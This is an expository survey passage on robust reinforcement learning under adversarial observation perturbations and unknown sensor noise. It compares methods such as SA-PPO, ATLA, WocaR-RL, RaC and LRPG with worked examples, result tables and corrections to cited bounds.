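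A designer can solve this equation by starting from any guess for $V$ and applying the right-hand side repeatedly, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. The method works because, when the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP in which its actions are the false states and its reward is the negative of the agent's.

Finding the best policy is harder. In an ordinary finite MDP, one policy is best from every starting state, and it needs no randomness. Zhang and colleagues show by example that neither holds with an adversary. Three states form a circle, and at each step the agent either stays or moves to the next state. It earns 1 for leaving state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary may show the agent any state at any time.

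| Policy | Worst return from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy on the clean problem | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The adversary can show the agent any observation, so to earn 100 from state 2, the agent must stay whatever it observes, which means it stays in every other state too. But then it earns 0 from state 1, where tossing a coin earns 50. No policy is therefore best from all three states. For a given distribution over starting states, some policy still has the highest worst-case return, but which policy that is can change with the distribution. Methods that improve a policy one state at a time therefore lose their usual justification.

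These results concern policies without memory. In the 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues looked at what memory adds, using a small grid with a goal and several traps. An adversary that could report a neighbouring square as the agent's position repeatedly drove the agent into a trap. The policy was an exact table, so the failure could not be due to a flaw in a neural network. With that adversary held fixed, the agent faces a POMDP, and a standard solver found a controller with eight memory states that earned nearly the full reward. The controller was found for that one adversary, though, and a new adversary could adapt to it.

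### An opponent that pushes

An adversary can also act on the robot instead of its sensors. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduces a second agent that applies forces to chosen points on the robot's body, such as the foot of a one-legged hopper. Both agents observe the true state and act at the same time, and the next state depends on both actions. The adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's, so the two play a zero-sum game.

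The adversary applies forces because many errors in a simulator have the same effect as an extra force. Higher friction, for example, acts like a push against the direction of motion at the point of contact. A policy that withstands the worst pushes should therefore cope with many modelling errors that nobody has listed, whereas domain randomisation needs a range for each parameter.

The designer holds the adversary fixed and improves the robot's policy for several rounds, then holds the policy fixed and improves the adversary, and repeats. The adversaries learned sensible tactics. For example, when a cart was moving fast with its pole upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up further and risked running out of track. A push the other way would have done less harm, since the cart could have slowed down.

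Pinto and colleagues compared the method with ordinary training on five simulated tasks. Even when tested with no disturbance, its best policy for a two-legged walker reached a reward of 5,854, against 5,418 for ordinary training, but the method gave no gain on the hopper or a swimming robot. Its policies were also more robust to changes in the robots' mass or the friction of the ground. However, the ordinary policies had trained without any disturbance, so the comparison does not show how much a learned adversary adds over random pushes or randomised friction.

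In this game, unlike in the state-adversarial MDP, the robot observes the true state. When the pushing adversary's policy is fixed, the robot therefore faces an ordinary MDP, which is easier to solve than the POMDP that false observations create. The largest permitted force corresponds to the attack budget, and an adversary allowed enough force can always stop the robot from completing its task.

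### Learning an adversary for the sensors

Attack-driven methods apply this scheme to observations by training the policy on runs that an adversary has corrupted. Early versions used whatever attack was available. In one 2020 experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained PPO on false states to which the agent's own value network gave a low value. The hopper's nominal return fell from 3,168 to 174 when half the training steps were attacked, and to 6 when all of them were. The attack also targets the wrong quantity, because the value of a false state is what the agent would earn if it were really there, not what it earns by acting as if it were. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the wider dilemma that attacks can make the task unsolvable if they are too strong, but the policy learns little if they are too weak.

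The adversary's problem is an MDP, so the designer can also solve it with reinforcement learning. In the 2021 method, a second neural network receives the true state $x$ and outputs a change to it, which the program clips to the budget. The policy acts on the altered state, the environment returns a reward, and PPO updates the adversary's network using the negative of that reward. This training requires running the policy many times, but not access to its internals.

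Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) then switches between one update of the policy and one of the adversary. On HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional, two-legged runner, this raised the return under the strongest of hundreds of attackers from −660 to 2,170. On Ant, the four-legged robot, the return reached only 33. Ant's state has 111 coordinates, and the adversary has to learn to change all of them at once. Giving the policy a memory raised Ant's return to 716, but a policy with memory trained without an adversary was not robust and earned −513.

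PA-ATLA, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2022, simplifies the adversary's task. The adversary picks a target action, which for a walking robot is only a few numbers, and a gradient step then finds a false state within the budget that pushes the policy towards that action. Both versions still train two agents. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) notes that they use twice the usual number of training steps and had been limited to algorithms that learn only from fresh runs, such as PPO.

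### Penalising changes of action

False observations do harm only by changing the agent's actions. Regularisation methods therefore add a penalty to the training objective for how much the action probabilities can change within the perturbation budget, which requires no extra runs.

The justification is a bound on the loss of return. The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ between two sets of action probabilities is half the sum of their absolute differences. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. Let $\pi^{wc}$ be the policy as disturbed by its worst adversary, and let $d^{\pi}$ be the distribution of states that the undisturbed policy visits, with later visits counting less. Then

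$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{wc})\ \le\ \frac{2\max|R|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim d^{\pi}}\Big[D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x),\,\pi^{wc}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The constant has two parts. Changing the action probabilities by a distance $D$ lowers the expected reward at that step by at most $2\max|R|\,D$, and adding this up over discounted steps gives a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The changed actions also lead the agent into different states, which adds $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$. The two terms sum to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$.

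In 2020 Zhang and colleagues published the constant as $2\,[1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2]\max|R|$, which leaves out the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the first term. Andam and colleagues corrected it in 2026. At $\gamma=0.99$ the correction raises the constant from 19,802 to 20,000 times the largest reward, so it changes little in practice.

The bound is exact in the left-or-right problem, which has one step, so $\gamma$ does not matter and the constant is 2. If a policy follows its observation with probability $q$ and otherwise waits, flipping the observation can move its action probabilities by a distance $q$ and lowers its expected reward by $2q$. In long problems the bound is very loose. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, no policy can lose more than 200, so the bound is informative only when the average distance is below 0.01. It still gives a reason to keep the distance small, but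 it is not a useful forecast of the loss.

SA-Reg is the penalty that follows most directly from the bound, and SA-PPO is PPO with that penalty added. For a robot, the policy usually outputs a mean action $\mu(x)$ and adds Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma$ in order to explore. The total variation distance is then awkward to compute, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a related measure that bounds it from above. The penalty for a visited state $x$ becomes

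$$\tfrac12\max_{y\in B(x)}\big(\mu(y)-\mu(x)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(y)-\mu(x)\big)$$

The penalty is the squared distance that the adversary can move the mean action, divided by twice the variance of the exploration noise. If the adversary can move a single motor command by 0.4 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty is 0.32, and the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{0.32/2}=0.4$.

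The maximum over $y$ is the difficult part. Simple gradient ascent from $y=x$ never moves, because the expression has its minimum there and its gradient is zero. One remedy is to add random noise to the gradient steps, and the other is to compute certified bounds on the network's output. For example, if a small network has one input near 1 and the budget is 0.1, the input lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Suppose one hidden unit computes $\max(0,2x-1)$, which must lie in $[0.8,1.2]$, and the other computes $\max(0,x)$, which must lie in $[0.9,1.1]$. If the output is three times the first minus twice the second, it must lie between $2.4-2.2=0.2$ and $3.6-1.8=1.8$.

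No input within the budget can produce an output outside that range. The true range is narrower, from 0.6 to 1.4, because both hidden units depend on the same input and cannot reach opposite extremes together. Tighter methods account for some of this dependence. A penalty based on certified bounds is never too small, but it can be too large, which may make the policy more cautious than necessary.

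In the 2020 experiments, the penalty worked best on a simulated humanoid whose state has 376 coordinates. Without attack, plain PPO scored 5,271 and SA-PPO scored 6,624. Under the strongest of five attacks, PPO fell to 884 and SA-PPO to 6,074. In Pong, changing each pixel by at most one level of brightness lowered a standard agent's score from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst. An agent trained with a similar penalty still scored 21.

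A heavier penalty does not always increase robustness. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues found that on the hopper, no penalty weight produced a worst-case return as high as that of their ATLA policies, and the largest weight reduced the nominal return to 1,436.

### Which changes matter

SA-Reg treats all changes of action alike, even though some are harmless and others disastrous. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun et al., 2022) gives the example of two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. A policy that takes the route near the bomb can have a small SA-Reg penalty and still be fragile, because one slightly wrong step ends the run.

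Radial, which Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2021, considers whether an action is good or bad. In PPO's ratio of new to old probability, it replaces the new probability with the worst one within the certified bounds. The worst is the lowest probability for an action with a positive advantage and the highest for one with a negative advantage. If a good action had probability 0.5 under the old policy and the adversary can push its new probability down to 0.4, the ratio is 0.8. Training then raises the action's probability under attack. But Radial still computes the advantage from undisturbed runs, so it doesn't count the harm from later attacks.

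WocaR-RL, the method of Liang and colleagues, does count it. It trains an extra network to estimate the return from taking action $a$ in state $x$ when the adversary attacks at every later step:

$$Q_{wc}(x,a)=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[R(x,a,x')+\gamma\min_{a'\in A_{adv}(x')}Q_{wc}(x',a')\Big]$$

The certified bounds give the set $A_{adv}(x')$ of actions that the adversary can induce in state $x'$. The network learns from runs the agent has already made, without training an adversary. The policy then favours actions with a high $Q_{wc}$, which steers it away from the bomb. A third component adds the SA-Reg penalty, with more weight in states where the choice of action matters most.

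Liang and colleagues reported that WocaR-RL got 20% more worst-case return than PA-ATLA on Walker2d, a two-legged robot, with about half the training samples. The WocaR-RL robot lowered its body, while the PA-ATLA robot hopped on one leg, which might be an adaptation to the particular adversary it trained with.

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) presents Advis, a method that estimates the worst-case return by reweighting ordinary training runs, without the extra network. At each step of a run, Advis divides the worst-case probability of the action taken by its actual probability. It multiplies these ratios to get the run's weight. If every action in a run of ten steps is 0.8 times as likely under attack, the run counts for $0.8^{10}\approx0.11$ of its usual weight. Over hundreds of steps, the product can become extremely small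 or large, so Advis uses short windows of each run and raises the budget gradually during training.

### From a penalty to a constraint

Researchers had noticed that adding SA-Reg to Radial, WocaR-RL or an attack-driven method usually helps. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) uses such a mixture for teams of agents, with attacked inputs in part of each training batch and the SA-PPO penalty on top. In *A Unified and Constrained View*, Andam and colleagues set out to explain why it works. For Radial they prove that

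$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{wc})\ \le\ -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi^{wc}}\big[A(x,a)\big]+\frac{2\gamma\max|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d^{\pi}}\big[D_{TV}\big]$$

The first term, Radial's objective, estimates the loss as if the attack changed the agent's actions but not the states it visits. The second term, the SA-Reg penalty, accounts for the change in states. Minimising both makes sense because Radial alone does not limit the second term.

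The parallel argument for WocaR-RL is weaker. Its bound also has two terms, one from WocaR-RL and one from SA-Reg. But the WocaR-RL term equals the negative of the loss being bounded, by a standard identity that the proofs use. Moving it to the left and dividing by 2 gives back the SA-Reg bound, so the inequality can't show what WocaR-RL contributes. In a different theorem in the paper, the WocaR-RL term is part of a lower bound on how much the worst-case return improves from one update to the next.

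All these methods need a weight on the penalty, which designers usually find by trial and error. Andam and colleagues replace it with a constraint. The new policy should have the highest return possible, provided that the worst adversary can take away no more than a fraction $\eta$ of the current policy's return $J(\pi_k)$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ J(\pi)\qquad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi)-J(\pi^{wc})\le\eta\,|J(\pi_k)|$$

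Regret and nominal return swap the roles they have in the problem that Jarne Ornia and colleagues pose. Regret here means the regret caused by the worst adversary within the budget.

Nobody can compute the left side of the constraint exactly, so the algorithm replaces it with one of the upper bounds, $C$. It trains the policy to maximize $J(\pi)-\lambda C$, where the multiplier $\lambda$ weights the penalty. After each round of training, $\lambda$ increases if $C$ exceeds the tolerance and decreases otherwise. The version with the SA-Reg bound is called RaC-SA, and the one with the Radial bound is called RaC-Radial. RaC-Mono instead requires that the worst-case return not fall from one update to the next.

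Because the SA-Reg bound is loose, the multiplier can keep rising when the true loss is already acceptable, until it reaches a ceiling that Andam and colleagues also had to tune. At $\gamma=0.99$ a return cannot exceed 100 times the largest reward, so a tolerance of 20% is at most 20 times that reward. The bound is 20,000 times the reward multiplied by the average distance, so it meets the tolerance only if that distance is below 0.001. Andam and colleagues also rescale the penalty's gradient to match that of the return, and omit terms for the change between successive policies. The trained policy is not guaranteed to meet the constraint.

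### Results under 2,328 attackers

Andam and colleagues tested each method on three tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. All policies had the same small network and trained for 2 million steps. For each method and task, they used 2,328 attackers: 600 learned adversaries of the 2021 type, 1,296 adversaries from PA-ATLA, and 432 that used Robust Sarsa, which learns how much return each action brings the finished policy and then alters observations to induce bad actions. Earlier evaluations used between 30 and 216 attackers. Each entry below gives the nominal return, then the return under the most damaging attacker. The ATLA, PA-ATLA and Advis rows come from the paper on importance sampling, which used the same tasks and numbers of attackers.

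| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| Radial | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| Radial with SA-Reg | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
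| WocaR-RL with SA-Reg | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |
| ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

The constraint made the largest difference on Walker2d. SA-Reg's return fell from 6,129 to 401 under attack, while RaC-SA had a 6% lower nominal return but still reached 3,866 under attack. On Hopper, the same change lowered the nominal return by over a third with no gain under attack. Adding SA-Reg to Radial or WocaR-RL raised the worst return on all three tasks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to WocaR-RL alone, because its rows omit the penalty that Liang and colleagues built into the method. The ATLA row likewise omits the memory and added penalty that gave the best results in 2021.

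On HalfCheetah, Radial lost only 26 points against its most damaging attacker, the smallest drop in the table. Five other methods scored higher under attack because they had higher scores to begin with.

These results call for caution because returns varied a great deal between runs (SA-Reg's return of 401 has a standard deviation of about 2,100) and because Andam and colleagues picked each reported policy for its performance under these same attackers. They also reported RaC-SA at a different tolerance on each task. Its return on Walker2d under Robust Sarsa attackers was 4,858 with a tolerance of 10%, but 1,679 with a tolerance of 50%. The learned multiplier therefore replaces one number that needs tuning with another, the tolerance.

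### How hard to attack

An attack can show that a policy is fragile but not that it is robust. The return under the strongest attacker found so far is only an upper limit on the worst-case return, and a better attacker may lower that limit. The 2021 experiments by Zhang and colleagues show how much the choice of attack matters, even when the policy and the budget are fixed.

| Attack | Walker2d, PPO | Walker2d, SA-PPO | Ant, PPO | Ant, SA-PPO |
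|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,472 | 4,487 | 5,687 | 4,292 |
| Uniform random noise | 3,007 | 4,867 | 5,261 | 4,986 |
| Largest change of action | 2,869 | 3,668 | 1,759 | 4,662 |
| Robust Sarsa | 1,336 | 3,808 | 268 | 3,412 |
| Learned adversary | 1,086 | 2,908 | −872 | 2,511 |

With random noise alone, plain PPO would look like the more robust choice for Ant. The learned adversary reverses that ranking.

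No single kind of attack is the strongest against every policy. In the 2026 tests on Walker2d, the 600 learned adversaries of the 2021 type never brought PA-ATLA's score below 4,701, while Robust Sarsa lowered it to 1,624. Against SA-Reg, the learned adversaries lowered the score to 401, compared with 803 for Robust Sarsa.

The settings of an attack also matter. In the paper on importance sampling, Andam and colleagues ran 432 versions of the PA-ATLA adversary against six defences and listed the strongest 5% for each. The lists had little in common, so an attacker tuned against one defence may have little effect on another. A researcher who tunes the attack on an old method and reuses it on a new one will tend to overestimate the new one's robustness.

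The way results are summarised can also change which policy looks best. An average over all attackers can favour a policy that fails completely against a few of them, but judging by the single worst attacker is harsh. On Walker2d, Advis did better than SA-Reg on the average over the most damaging 2% of attackers, and SA-Reg did better when the average covered a larger share. The 2% average is more relevant to an owner who expects a determined opponent than to one who is mainly worried about unlucky sensor errors.

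Thorough attacks take a lot of computation. On HalfCheetah, plain PPO trained in 1.2 hours, SA-Reg in 2.2, RaC-SA in 2.5 and PA-ATLA in 4.6 hours. Attacking one method on one task took 1,382 processor-hours, because most of the attackers are policies that train for 2 million steps, as many as their target did. The full comparison of eight methods on three tasks in *A Unified and Constrained View* took about 33,000 processor-hours, nearly four years on a single processor core, not counting the search for good training settings. A smaller search may be enough for a first check. When Andam and colleagues tried random settings for Robust Sarsa against PA-ATLA, the strongest attacks came closer to the full search's as the number of settings rose from 7 to 56, but none surpassed them.

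## Training when the noise is unknown

An attack budget is also an assumption about the disturbance. In the left-or-right problem, the best worst-case policy changes from following the sensor to waiting when the budget reaches 2, and a designer who does not know how far readings can drift has no basis for setting the budget above or below that threshold. Jarne Ornia and colleagues assume neither a budget nor a distribution. They consider networked machines whose sensors fail and whose messages arrive late in ways that nobody has modelled. Training under one guessed disturbance may then produce behaviour that makes sense only under that guess, such as inverting the sensor. They instead look for policies that noise barely changes, whatever its distribution, and fix in advance how much clean return the search may give up.

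### Four nested sets

Suppose for the moment that the kernel $T$ is known. The noise disadvantage of a policy in state $x$ is the return the agent loses if noise affects its action once and never again:

$$D^{\pi}(x,T)=V^{\pi}(x)-\sum_{a}\langle\pi,T\rangle(a\mid x)\,Q^{\pi}(x,a)$$

Here $V^{\pi}(x)$ is the policy's return from $x$ without noise, and $Q^{\pi}(x,a)$ is its return if it first takes action $a$ and then continues without noise. Jarne Ornia and colleagues use this quantity to define four sets of policies.

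| Set | Condition | Membership depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Constant policies | Same action probabilities in every state | Neither the noise nor the task |
| Fixed points of the kernel | $\langle\pi,T\rangle=\pi$ | The noise |
| Policies with zero noise disadvantage | $D^{\pi}(x,T)=0$ in every state | The noise and the task |
| Maximally robust policies | $\rho(\pi,T)\le 0$ | The noise and the task |

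Each set contains the one above it. A constant policy is a fixed point. If it takes action $a$ with probability $v(a)$ everywhere, its disturbed version takes $a$ with probability $\sum_y T(y\mid x)\,v(a)=v(a)$, because each row of the kernel $T$ sums to 1.

A fixed point has zero noise disadvantage because its disturbed version is the same policy, so the sum in the definition equals $V^{\pi}(x)$.

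A policy with zero noise disadvantage also has zero regret, even though noise affects every step rather than just one. Let $G$ be the largest difference, over all states, between the policy's return without noise and its return with noise at every step. Because the noise disadvantage is zero, the first noisy action does not reduce the return, so any difference arises from the next state onward. That difference is at most $G$ and is discounted by $\gamma$. Hence $G\le\gamma G$, which is possible only if $G=0$.

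These sets can differ. Suppose a sensor confuses rooms on the same floor of a building but never mistakes the floor. Any policy that acts the same way in every room on a floor is then a fixed point, even if it acts differently on different floors and so is not constant. Now suppose a robot can pass a pillar equally well on either side. A policy that picks the side from a noisy reading has zero noise disadvantage, but it is not a fixed point because noise changes what it does.

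The left-or-right problem has a maximally robust policy with a nonzero disadvantage. Under this policy, the agent waits when it observes "left" and tosses a coin between the two sides when it observes "right". It earns 0.3 on the clean problem. With error rate $p$ on both sides, noise lowers its return by $0.6p$ when the goal is on the left and raises it by $0.6p$ when the goal is on the right, so its regret is zero. The policy is robust only under this symmetric kernel, and its return drops to 0 if the sensor sticks at "right".

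Policies that perform better with noise also satisfy the condition $\rho\le 0$, including the useless one that inverts the observation. Constant policies are often useless too. For example, a walking robot that sends its motors the same commands in every posture falls over with or without noise.

### An error about reward functions

The reward determines how many policies besides the fixed points are maximally robust. If the reward is the same everywhere, all policies earn the same, so all of them are maximally robust. But Jarne Ornia and colleagues write that in any problem where every policy keeps visiting all the states, some reward function makes the fixed points the only maximally robust policies.

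Their proof does not establish this. For each policy that is not a fixed point, it builds a separate reward function under which noise is supposed to hurt that policy, but the claim requires a single reward function that works for all such policies.

The claim is false for a simple problem in which the left-or-right choice repeats forever, with a new random side each time and no option to wait. Each policy has a mirror image, which swaps the probabilities of going left and going right. On either side, the expected rewards of the two policies add up to the sum of the rewards for the two actions, with or without noise. Noise therefore raises one policy's expected reward by as much as it lowers the other's, so their regrets are equal and opposite. Following and inverting are mirror images, and neither is a fixed point, but under any reward function at least one of them has a regret of zero or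 less.

The training method needs only the inclusions, which hold. If the failed claim were true, only fixed points would be robust for some tasks, which would be a reason to aim for them. Without that claim, seeking only fixed points may reduce return for no benefit.

### A kernel chosen for its fixed points

A designer who does not know the true kernel $T$ cannot compute its fixed points, but constant policies are fixed points of every kernel. If the designer trains with a design kernel $\tilde T$ that has no other fixed points, any policy that reaches a fixed point of $\tilde T$ is constant, and so is also a fixed point of $T$.

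If a chain of possible misreadings leads from any state to any other, the kernel's only fixed points are constant policies. In the state where a fixed-point policy is most likely to take a given action, the action's probability is an average of its probabilities in the states that the sensor might report. An average can equal the maximum only if every term does, so the action has the same probability in all those states. Repeating the argument along the chain covers every state, so the policy is constant. Adding Gaussian or uniform noise to continuous states has the same effect.

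The design kernel is thus meant to show where the policy's actions depend on its observations, not to predict the noise.

Policies that do any useful work stop short of being constant, so partial progress must count too. Suppose that in every state the policy is within total variation distance $a$ of one constant policy. Its disturbed version is an average of the policy's own rows, so it also lies within $a$ of that constant policy, and the two are at most $2a$ apart. The bound used to justify SA-Reg then gives, for every kernel,

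$$\rho(\pi,T)\ \le\ \frac{4a\max|R|}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

At $\gamma=0.99$ this bound is informative only if $a$ is below 0.005.

A low penalty under the design kernel does not guarantee that $a$ is small. For example, a policy on a row of 101 positions, numbered 0 to 100, might step forward with probability $n/100$ at position $n$. The design kernel might report the position one too high or one too low, each a quarter of the time, and leave it unchanged when the error would pass the end of the row. Averaging the policy over this noise changes the probability of stepping forward by 0.0025 at each end and not at all elsewhere. The policy is therefore almost a fixed point, yet a sensor stuck at 100 makes the robot step forward every time at position 0, where it should never do so. The width of the design noise thus still affects what kind of robustness a designer gets. Jarne Ornia and colleagues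 acknowledge that two design kernels can lead to very different policies.

### Lexicographically robust policy gradient

The training method, lexicographically robust policy gradient (LRPG), ranks two objectives lexicographically, as in alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only between words with the same first letter. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms that maximise one reward and then, among the policies that do so, maximise another. Their main application ranks safety above performance, for a designer who wants the safest policy attainable but does not know how safe a policy can be.

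LRPG puts the clean return first and robustness second. The order matters. With robustness first, the agent in the left-or-right problem would wait, because that is the best constant policy. With the return strictly first, it would always follow the observation, because no other policy earns 1. The tolerance $\delta$ opens a range between the two, and LRPG looks for the policy in that range with the lowest penalty

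$$K(\pi)=\tfrac12\sum_{x}\mu(x)\sum_{a}\big(\pi(a\mid x)-\langle\pi,\tilde T\rangle(a\mid x)\big)^2$$

where $\mu(x)$ is the long-run fraction of time the agent spends in $x$. At each step, the agent acts on the true state $x$ and receives its reward as usual. The program then samples a false state $y$ from $\tilde T(\cdot\mid x)$, but the agent never acts on it. The program only compares what the policy prescribes in the two states and moves $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ a little toward $\pi(\cdot\mid y)$.

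In the ledge example, the policy steps forward with probability 0 at the edge and 0.5 near it. If the program samples "near" when the robot is at the edge and moves the policy there a tenth of the way toward the policy for "near", the probability of stepping forward at the edge rises to 0.05. The robot is then slightly more likely to step off even when its sensor is right. Robustness in this sense means that the policy's actions depend less on what it observes, and only the limit on lost return keeps the policy from becoming insensitive to differences that matter.

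A multiplier $\lambda$ enforces that limit. Any policy-gradient algorithm, such as PPO, can supply the direction $\nabla J$ that raises the clean return. If $g$ is the direction that raises the penalty, the policy's parameters $\theta$ and the multiplier change by

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+(\beta_1+\lambda\beta_2)\nabla J-\beta_2\,g,\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\hat J-\delta-J)\big)$$

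The positive numbers $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\eta$ are step sizes. The program records the clean return until it stops improving and uses the last value as $\hat J$. Suppose $\hat J=1$, $\delta=0.3$ and $\eta=0.1$. If the return falls to 0.65, the multiplier rises by $0.1\times(0.7-0.65)=0.005$, and the next update gives more weight to the return. If the return is above 0.7, the multiplier falls until it reaches zero.

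A newer lexicographic method, *LPPG-RL* (2025), finds its updates by projection, using a fast algorithm for that step. It was tested on two-dimensional navigation tasks, not on problems with noisy observations.

In their experiments, Jarne Ornia and colleagues set the tolerance to 0.99 times $\hat J$, which taken literally would let the policy lose 99% of its clean return. They must have meant that it should keep 99%, because they chose the setting "to deviate as little as possible from the primary objective". The clean returns they report are all within 4% of the ordinary algorithms' returns, which also fits a tolerance of 1%. With so small a tolerance, the method can achieve much only in tasks that have many nearly optimal policies, some less dependent on observations than others. On small grid tasks with lava or moving obstacles, LRPG lost less return to random noise than the ordinary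 algorithms did.

### A tolerance of 0.3

In the left-or-right problem, a tolerance of 0.3 requires a clean return of at least 0.7. A policy that follows the observation with probability $q$ and otherwise waits earns $0.6+0.4q$ without noise. If the design kernel has error rate $\tilde p$, the penalty is $\tilde p^2q^2$, so the best choice is the smallest $q$ that meets the requirement, whatever $\tilde p$ is. With this choice, $q=0.25$, the agent waits three times out of four, and its return under error rate $p$ is $0.7-0.5p$.

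| Policy | No noise | $p=0.05$ | $p=0.3$ | Adversary with free flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the observation | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −1 |
| Follow with probability 0.25, otherwise wait | 0.7 | 0.675 | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| Wait | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

At an error rate of 0.05, noise lowers the mixture's return by 0.025 and plain following's by 0.1. The mixture's robustness regret is therefore a quarter as large, but its return under noise is still 0.225 lower, because its clean return is 0.3 lower and it loses only 0.075 less to noise.

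Following does best when the error rate $p$ is below 0.2, waiting does best when it is above 0.2, and all three policies tie at $p=0.2$. The mixture therefore never beats both of the others, and it makes sense only as a hedge for a designer who cannot say whether the error rate will be above or below 0.2. It keeps some of the gain from a good sensor, and an adversary cannot push its return below 0.2.

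Even this depends on waiting earning 0.6. If waiting earned nothing, the tolerance would require $q=0.7$, and the return under noise would be $0.7(1-2p)$, compared with $1-2p$ for following. The regret would drop from $2p$ to $1.4p$, but only because the policy earns less without noise, and its return would be lower at every error rate below 0.5. Seeking near-constant policies helps when some constant policy earns a good return on the task.

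The tolerance also sets a minimum return rather than a target, because the update keeps the weight $\beta_1$ on the return even when the minimum is met. If the design kernel reports a random side ($\tilde p=0.5$), the update above converges to $q=0.8(\beta_1/\beta_2+\lambda)$. With equal step sizes, the multiplier is zero, $q$ is 0.8 and the clean return is 0.92, well above the 0.7 that the designer would accept. $q$ falls to 0.25 only if $\beta_1$ is less than about a third of $\beta_2$. Skalse and colleagues require the reverse, that $\beta_2$ become negligible relative to $\beta_1$ during training. Their method also shrinks the tolerance to zero, so the two conditions are consistent. With a fixed tolerance of 0.3, the same schedule would lead the policy to always follow the observation, leaving the tolerance unused.

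The penalty avoids one defect of robustness regret. It measures how much noise changes the actions, regardless of whether the change helps, so a policy that inverts the observation gets the same penalty as one that follows it, and its negative regret gives it no advantage. However, like SA-Reg, it also penalises harmless changes, such as passing the pillar on the other side. Jarne Ornia and colleagues therefore tried penalising the noise disadvantage instead. This gives the policy more freedom, but the argument for the design kernel no longer holds, because a helpful misreading can cancel a harmful one under $\tilde T$, while the true kernel weights them differently.

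Where a designer can learn a model, Jarne Ornia and colleagues expect that other methods may do better than LRPG.

### Rewarding randomness

A more widely used method also names no noise distribution. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning pays the agent for acting unpredictably:

$$J_{\alpha}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(x_t,a_t)+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x_t)\big)\Big],\qquad \mathcal{H}(\pi)=\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{1}{\pi(a)}$$

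The entropy $\mathcal H$ is zero if the policy always takes the same action in a state, and greatest if it takes all actions equally often. SAC, one of the algorithms in the randomisation study by Hamed and colleagues, is trained to maximise both reward and entropy. Researchers had long suspected that maximising entropy makes policies robust. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, worked out which disturbances it protects against.

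The clearest result concerns an adversary that changes the reward. Take $\alpha=1$ and a single choice between two actions with rewards $r(a)$ of 2 and 1. The adversary may substitute any rewards $\tilde r(a)$ that satisfy

$$\log\sum_a\exp\big(r(a)-\tilde r(a)\big)\le b$$

The exponential makes large cuts use up a lot of the budget, and raising the reward of one action frees some budget for cutting another. For any policy, the worst expected reward is its original expected reward plus its entropy minus $b$. Since $b$ does not depend on the policy, maximising the worst case is the same as maximising expected reward plus entropy.

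With $b=\log 2\approx0.69$, the smallest budget that allows the original rewards, the adversary can reduce the earnings of an agent that always takes the better action to 1.31 by cutting that action's reward and letting the other rise without limit. The maximum-entropy policy takes the better action 73% of the time. The adversary's best response to this policy is to set both rewards to 1.62, so the agent earns 1.62.

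*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) also proves the converse, that for any set of reward functions, maximum-entropy training on some single reward finds the policy with the best worst case over the set. This result is of limited use to a designer, who has to solve the robust problem before writing down that reward, because it is the logarithm of the policy's action probabilities.

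For changed dynamics, Eysenbach and Levine prove a lower bound instead of an equality. To protect a positive reward $R$ over a run of $n$ steps, the designer trains with maximum entropy on a more pessimistic reward,

$$\bar R(x,a)=\frac1n\log R(x,a)+\mathcal{H}\big(P(\cdot\mid x,a)\big)$$

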